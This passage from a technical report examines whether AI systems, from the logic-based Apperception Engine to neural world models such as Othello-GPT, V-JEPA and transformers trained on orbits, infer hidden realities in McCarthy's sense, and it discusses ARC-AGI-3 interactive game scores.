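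Simplicity matters because a program can always explain a record by inventing a separate hidden state for each moment, which amounts to repeating the record. To find a simpler theory, the engine works through templates that limit how many objects, properties and rules a theory may have, and gradually loosens the limits. For each template, a general-purpose logic solver finds the simplest theory that reproduces the record. The engine keeps the simplest one found within the time limit, which in the experiments was four hours on an ordinary desktop computer.

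The theory must also satisfy what Evans and colleagues call conditions of unity. Spatial unity requires a chain of relations to connect every object to every other. Conceptual unity requires every property to belong to a set of mutually exclusive alternatives, such as on and off, and every relation to obey a similar constraint. The other two conditions are that each state satisfies all the constraints and that causal rules link each state to the next. The engine starts without the concepts "body" or "behind", but it assumes that there are lasting objects and that the same laws apply to all objects of a type. This is a more general kind of built-in knowledge than McCarthy had in mind.

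The engine's occlusion tasks are the closest to McCarthy's puzzle, though Evans and colleagues don't make the comparison. Objects move along the rows of a grid, one to a row, at different speeds, and reappear at the other side when they reach the edge. An "eye" below each column sees only the nearest object in it. The engine receives the positions of the objects in view and has to work out where the others are. It got every missing value right in 18 of 20 tasks. The tasks are easier than McCarthy's puzzle in one respect, because the engine's input identifies each visible object, while McCarthy's visitor sees only colours and has to work out that there are objects at all.

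The engine had to infer more in the tests on cellular automata, in which 11 cells in a ring switch on or off according to their own state and their neighbours'. Evans and colleagues did not specify which cells were neighbours, so the engine had to invent that relation to explain the readings. It predicted the last step correctly for 249 of the 256 possible rule sets. It did much worse at working back to the first step, because under more than half of the rule sets the first change wipes out all the information about the starting state, and no reasoning can recover it.

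Evans and colleagues also tested two neural networks, which did badly. One was a small network with two layers of 20 units, and the other was a recurrent network, a type designed for sequences. They trained each network from scratch on a single sequence, and the sequences averaged less than 300 bits. They blame the recurrent network's poor results on this shortage of data. The comparison shows that the engine needs very little data, but it doesn't show what a network could learn from thousands of such sequences.

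They then removed parts of the engine to see which ones mattered. Without conceptual unity, its score fell from 97.3 per cent to 5.3 per cent on the cellular automata and from 73.3 per cent to zero on rhythms and tunes. The engine handles the frame problem by assuming that a fact remains true until an incompatible fact replaces it. If "on" and "off" don't exclude each other, a cell that switches off also counts as on, and facts accumulate until they carry no information. The experiment therefore shows that this way of handling change needs exclusive alternatives. It doesn't show that all four conditions are essential, since removing spatial unity lowered the score on the automata only to 95.7 per cent.

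The engine has other limits. A person or another program must first divide its inputs into symbols such as "on" and "off", although Evans and colleagues mention an extension in which a simple neural network does this. Its rules are deterministic, and the search is so large that the engine can handle only small or medium-sized problems. In one test, a single wrong reading made the basic version invent hidden states that counted the steps up to the error. A version that tolerates errors still scored 88 per cent with 30 per cent of the readings wrong, but it needed sequences of about 30 steps, compared with 10 for the basic version.

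The engine also has no way to act, so the published version could not make the clicks needed to play McCarthy's puzzle. Evans and colleagues left adding actions for later work. When two theories fit the record equally well, the engine has to pick one, whereas a visitor to McCarthy's page can look for a click that would tell them apart.

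## Do neural world models infer what is hidden?

The Apperception Engine writes its theories in logic, which people can read. A neural network stores what it has learned as millions of numbers, so it is much harder to tell whether it has inferred anything about a hidden reality. McCarthy allowed that AI might succeed without logic, and world models are the neural programs closest to what he asked for.

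### How a world model works

A typical world model has three parts. An encoder *e* turns the observations so far, such as video frames, into a hidden state *z*, which is a list of numbers. A transition function *g* predicts the next hidden state from the current one and the action *a*. A decoder *d*, which some models leave out, predicts the next observation. In symbols,

*z*ₜ = *e*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ), *ẑ*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ), *x̂*ₜ₊₁ = *d*(*ẑ*ₜ₊₁),

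where the hats mark predictions. Training adjusts all the parts to make the predictions more accurate. A program can then try out a series of actions in the model before taking any of them. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, trace this use from a 2018 model by Ha and Schmidhuber to the later systems PlaNet and Dreamer.

The encoder needs earlier observations because the latest one may lack something important. In McCarthy's puzzle, for example, a good hidden state would still include orange squares that the blue strip has covered again.

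A model with a decoder has to predict every pixel, including details that nobody could predict, such as the flutter of each leaf on a tree. The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, avoids this by predicting only in the hidden space. Meta's V-JEPA, a version for video, learns by filling in missing parts of a clip. Its training reduces

‖*p*(*f*(visible part)) − *f*′(missing part)‖₁,

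the total absolute difference between two lists of numbers. Here *f* is the encoder, *p* is the predictor and *f*′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The encoder is free to drop unpredictable details. It could also cheat by giving every clip the same representation, which would make prediction trivial, and the slowly updated copy helps to prevent this.

### Why good predictions are not enough

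Yuan and Liu give an example of two laws that predict the same motion. Under one, the pull towards a centre weakens with the square of the distance, and under the other it grows in proportion to the distance. In suitable units, both pull with strength 1 at distance 1, so an object that starts there with sideways speed 1 moves in the same circle under either law. Even if a model predicted this circle perfectly for ever, nobody could tell from its predictions which law it had learned.

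A different experiment, releasing an object from rest at distance 2, distinguishes the two laws. The pull on the object is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second, so after 0.4 units of time it is at distance 1.98 under the first and 1.84 under the second. Yuan and Liu prove, under some mathematical assumptions about the set of possible laws, that a learner can recover the law to any desired accuracy exactly when some available experiment distinguishes every pair of laws. Releasing the object serves the same purpose as a click in McCarthy's puzzle.

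Even when the data distinguish the possibilities, a network may learn only as much about reality as its training task requires. Finding out how much it has learned takes other kinds of tests. None of the studies below set out to answer McCarthy, so the comparison with his examples is this report's interpretation.

### Reading and editing a hidden board

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move turns over the opposing discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network saw each game only as a list of squares, without the rules, the board or the discs' colours. In McCarthy's terms, the moves were the appearance and the board was the reality behind them.

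After training, the network's first choice of move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorising games doesn't explain this, because Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any of the games that began with a chosen one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares, against roughly 26 per cent for similar probes of an untrained network. To check that the network used this information, they altered its activity until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) notes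 that the evidence includes boards that ordinary play can't reach, so the network could not have learned how to respond to them from its games.

One worry was that the probe might have computed the board itself rather than read it from the network. The probe had two layers, and simpler linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) resolved most of this worry. The network represents a disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, rather than as black or white. These labels change every turn even when the disc's colour stays the same, so linear probes trained to predict colour did poorly. A linear probe works with the "mine" and "yours" labels, and adding a vector to the network's activity is enough to change the board it represents.

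A probe can also do fairly well even if the network hasn't followed the game, because knowing who played on each square reveals much of the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with guesses that ignore all the flips, and finds that the claim of a world model holds most strongly for the "mine" and "yours" labels. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains networks on several versions of the rules and finds that a probe for one version can edit boards in another about as well as that version's own probe.

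It is less clear that the network treats the board as a single thing it can use for other purposes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) retrained networks on small invented tasks in which the answer depended only on the board. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 on this test after learning Othello and 0.71 without learning it. Learning Othello lowered its score for telling different boards apart from 0.84 to 0.62. When they retrained another type of network to output the board, the network often produced a wrong board with the right set of legal moves, which was all its original training had required.

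The training data matter too. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that simple probes of the network trained on random games can tell legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule a move breaks. But it also cites an earlier finding that a version trained on championship games produced mostly invalid games when researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones.

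Othello-GPT contains a representation of the hidden board that researchers can read and edit, and the edits change its predicted moves as expected. But inferring the board is easier than solving McCarthy's puzzle, because a list of moves determines the board exactly, while one picture of his coloured squares can fit several stacks. Researchers also have to know what they are looking for before they can train a probe, so they could not have found Dalton's atoms this way before someone had thought of atoms.

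### Recovering a law from orbits

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network that predicts planets' positions discovers gravity. They compared that discovery to the step from Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, to Isaac Newton, who explained them by a force. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

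They then retrained it to predict the force on each planet and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind its answers. Newton's law is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, all nonsensical. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). Three of the five did not involve distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when the learner received the true masses, positions and velocities.

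That comparison is not entirely fair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network that sees only positions can hardly infer the mass, yet the force is proportional to it. This could explain errors in the size of the force, but not why distance disappeared from the law, since distance can be calculated from the positions. The orbits could also rule out the alternative law in Yuan and Liu's example, which produces ellipses centred on the sun, whereas real orbits have the sun off-centre.

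Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its internal map. Without an accurate map, it could not compute distances, let alone forces.

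Liu and colleagues gave a transformer continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. When the transformer could see 100 past positions, it still did not learn forces well. Linear probes instead recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse, with an *R*² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect. When it could see only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force with an *R*² of about 0.999.

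Two positions are enough because, for a short time step Δ*t*,

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*²,

where *r* is now the position and *a* the acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the third is the effect of the force. A network with only two positions cannot fit an ellipse, so it has to work out the force.

The experiment shows that a transformer can represent a force that never appears in its data. But Liu and colleagues got this result by restricting the network to the information that Newton's theory requires. That restriction is a kind of built-in concept, though more general than "body" or "behind". They also used a simpler set of orbits than Vafa and colleagues, and they probed for forces without testing whether the network could apply them to new tasks. The network with the longer context predicted orbits better, so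 a programmer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen that one, which learned Kepler's ellipses.

By McCarthy's standard, the network had still learned something real, because no single position shows the ellipse and the ellipse stays the same while the planet moves. But it had not learned the cause of the orbit, which it would need to predict the planet's motion if, say, a passing star disturbed it.

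### Objects that go out of sight

McCarthy's list of hidden realities included objects in boxes, and he doubted that a program could easily learn from sense data that objects last. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested this with V-JEPA. They borrowed a method from infant research that relies on babies looking longer at impossible events. They showed V-JEPA pairs of clips, one of a possible event and one of an impossible event, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. The network passed if its prediction error, or "surprise", was higher for the impossible clip.

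V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on a benchmark called IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel; guessing would score 50 per cent on each. A network that predicted pixels did little better than untrained networks. A smaller V-JEPA scored between 71 and 86 per cent on clips testing object persistence, but it was no better than untrained networks at collisions or at detecting when one solid object passes through another. Training on only 128 hours of video was enough to score above 70 per cent on IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a network can learn intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects, contrary to McCarthy's advice. However, for each property and model they chose the length of past video that gave the best score, which somewhat inflates the results.

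However, prediction error can rise for other reasons. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a small JEPA trained from pixels has higher prediction error when an object is teleported, but teleporting an object also changes the image suddenly. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) found that a colour change alone also raises this model's error.

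Their most telling experiment used Meta's later model, V-JEPA 2. A ball dropped towards either a solid platform or a hole, and then either stopped at that height or kept falling. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the hole. The model's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether over the platform or the hole, so the error depended on the motion rather than on whether the motion was possible. V-JEPA was already weak on solidity, so this does not overturn the result about persistence, but it does show that a high error is not a reliable sign of an impossible event.

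Another problem is that most tests average the error over much of the picture or clip, which, as *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out, can obscure whether the model reacted to the impossible event or to something else. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, avoided this by examining only the region where an object was hidden. They hid a moving ball from V-JEPA 2 and compared the model's prediction for that region with the encoder's representations of two scenes, one with the ball still there and one without it.

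At the moment the ball disappeared, the middle-sized model's prediction was closer to the world with the ball than to the world without it in 92 per cent of 60 scenes. About a quarter of a second later, this was true in none of them, though a faint trace of the ball remained. The model kept the ball for about 1.1 seconds if Xie and Alanwar also hid most of the rest of the picture, as in its training. But in ordinary conditions it filled the gap with whatever surrounded it.

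The encoder's output contained information about the hidden ball, but the predictor hardly used it. When a box closed over the ball and moved away, a probe of the encoder could still tell whether the box held a ball at least 91 per cent of the time over the next 3.5 seconds. This is not quite the same as remembering, because the encoder processes all the frames together. The same probe found the ball in only 2 per cent of the predictor's outputs after the box had been closed for half a second. Cosmos, a video model from Nvidia that works differently, kept track of a ball in a stationary box but not in a moving one.

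After only 3,000 extra training steps on artificial scenes with boxes, the V-JEPA 2 predictor placed the ball in the box every time, and its IntPhys score rose from 84 to 93 per cent. But training on scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame also raised the score, to 89 per cent. A higher score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned that objects persist.

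Training with boxes also overcorrected the predictor. In another test, the last frames showed that a hidden ball had gone, but in most scenes the retrained predictor still placed it in the hidden region for the first 1.6 seconds. McCarthy wanted machines that withdraw a conclusion when new facts contradict it. Xie and Alanwar tested only a few models on simple rendered scenes, so other video models may do better. Their results suggest that networks can learn from video that hidden objects persist, but training on ordinary video does not guarantee it. The Apperception Engine, which assumes lasting objects from the start, did much better, though on its own, simpler occlusion tasks.

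### Finding the rules by acting

V-JEPA only processes video, whereas a visitor to McCarthy's puzzle interacts with it by clicking. The nearest modern equivalent to the puzzle is *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of small games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of machine reasoning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the controls, the rules or the goal. A game can also have state that the grid doesn't show.

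The score for each level depends on how many actions the program takes compared with a good human player. If the person finishes in *h* actions and the program in *a*, the program scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap. A program that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Trying moves at random almost never works. The Foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept only games that at least two could finish.

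When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. By June, Opus 4.8 had reached 1.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the model read the games "as objects & systems, not pictures", a contrast very close to McCarthy's distinction between appearance and reality. Both scores date from the benchmark's first few months and don't indicate what later models can do.

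The Foundation measures official scores on a standard setup, without special software, because it found that such software can make an enormous difference. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97 per cent with software that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. In another game, it scored zero with or without the software. The first result shows that the model could read the grid and control the game. But the researchers had supplied some of the strategy, which is part of what the Foundation wants to test.

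A high score on the standard setup would be good evidence that a neural network can act, notice what changes and work out unknown rules, as the puzzle requires. But the score measures only behaviour, so it would not show what hidden state, if any, the network used. The standard setup also carries each reply forward to the next turn, so a model can keep its theory of the game in written notes. And developers may have trained their models on similar games, a practice that the Foundation suspects inflated scores on its earlier tests.

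The games also do not require a program to invent the idea of an object. Their designers deliberately used only basic concepts that people already have, including objects that can persist, move, collide and hide one another. These concepts appear many times in a frontier model's training data. Much like McCarthy's human visitors, the model therefore starts with the concepts of "body" and "behind" and still has to find the particular facts.
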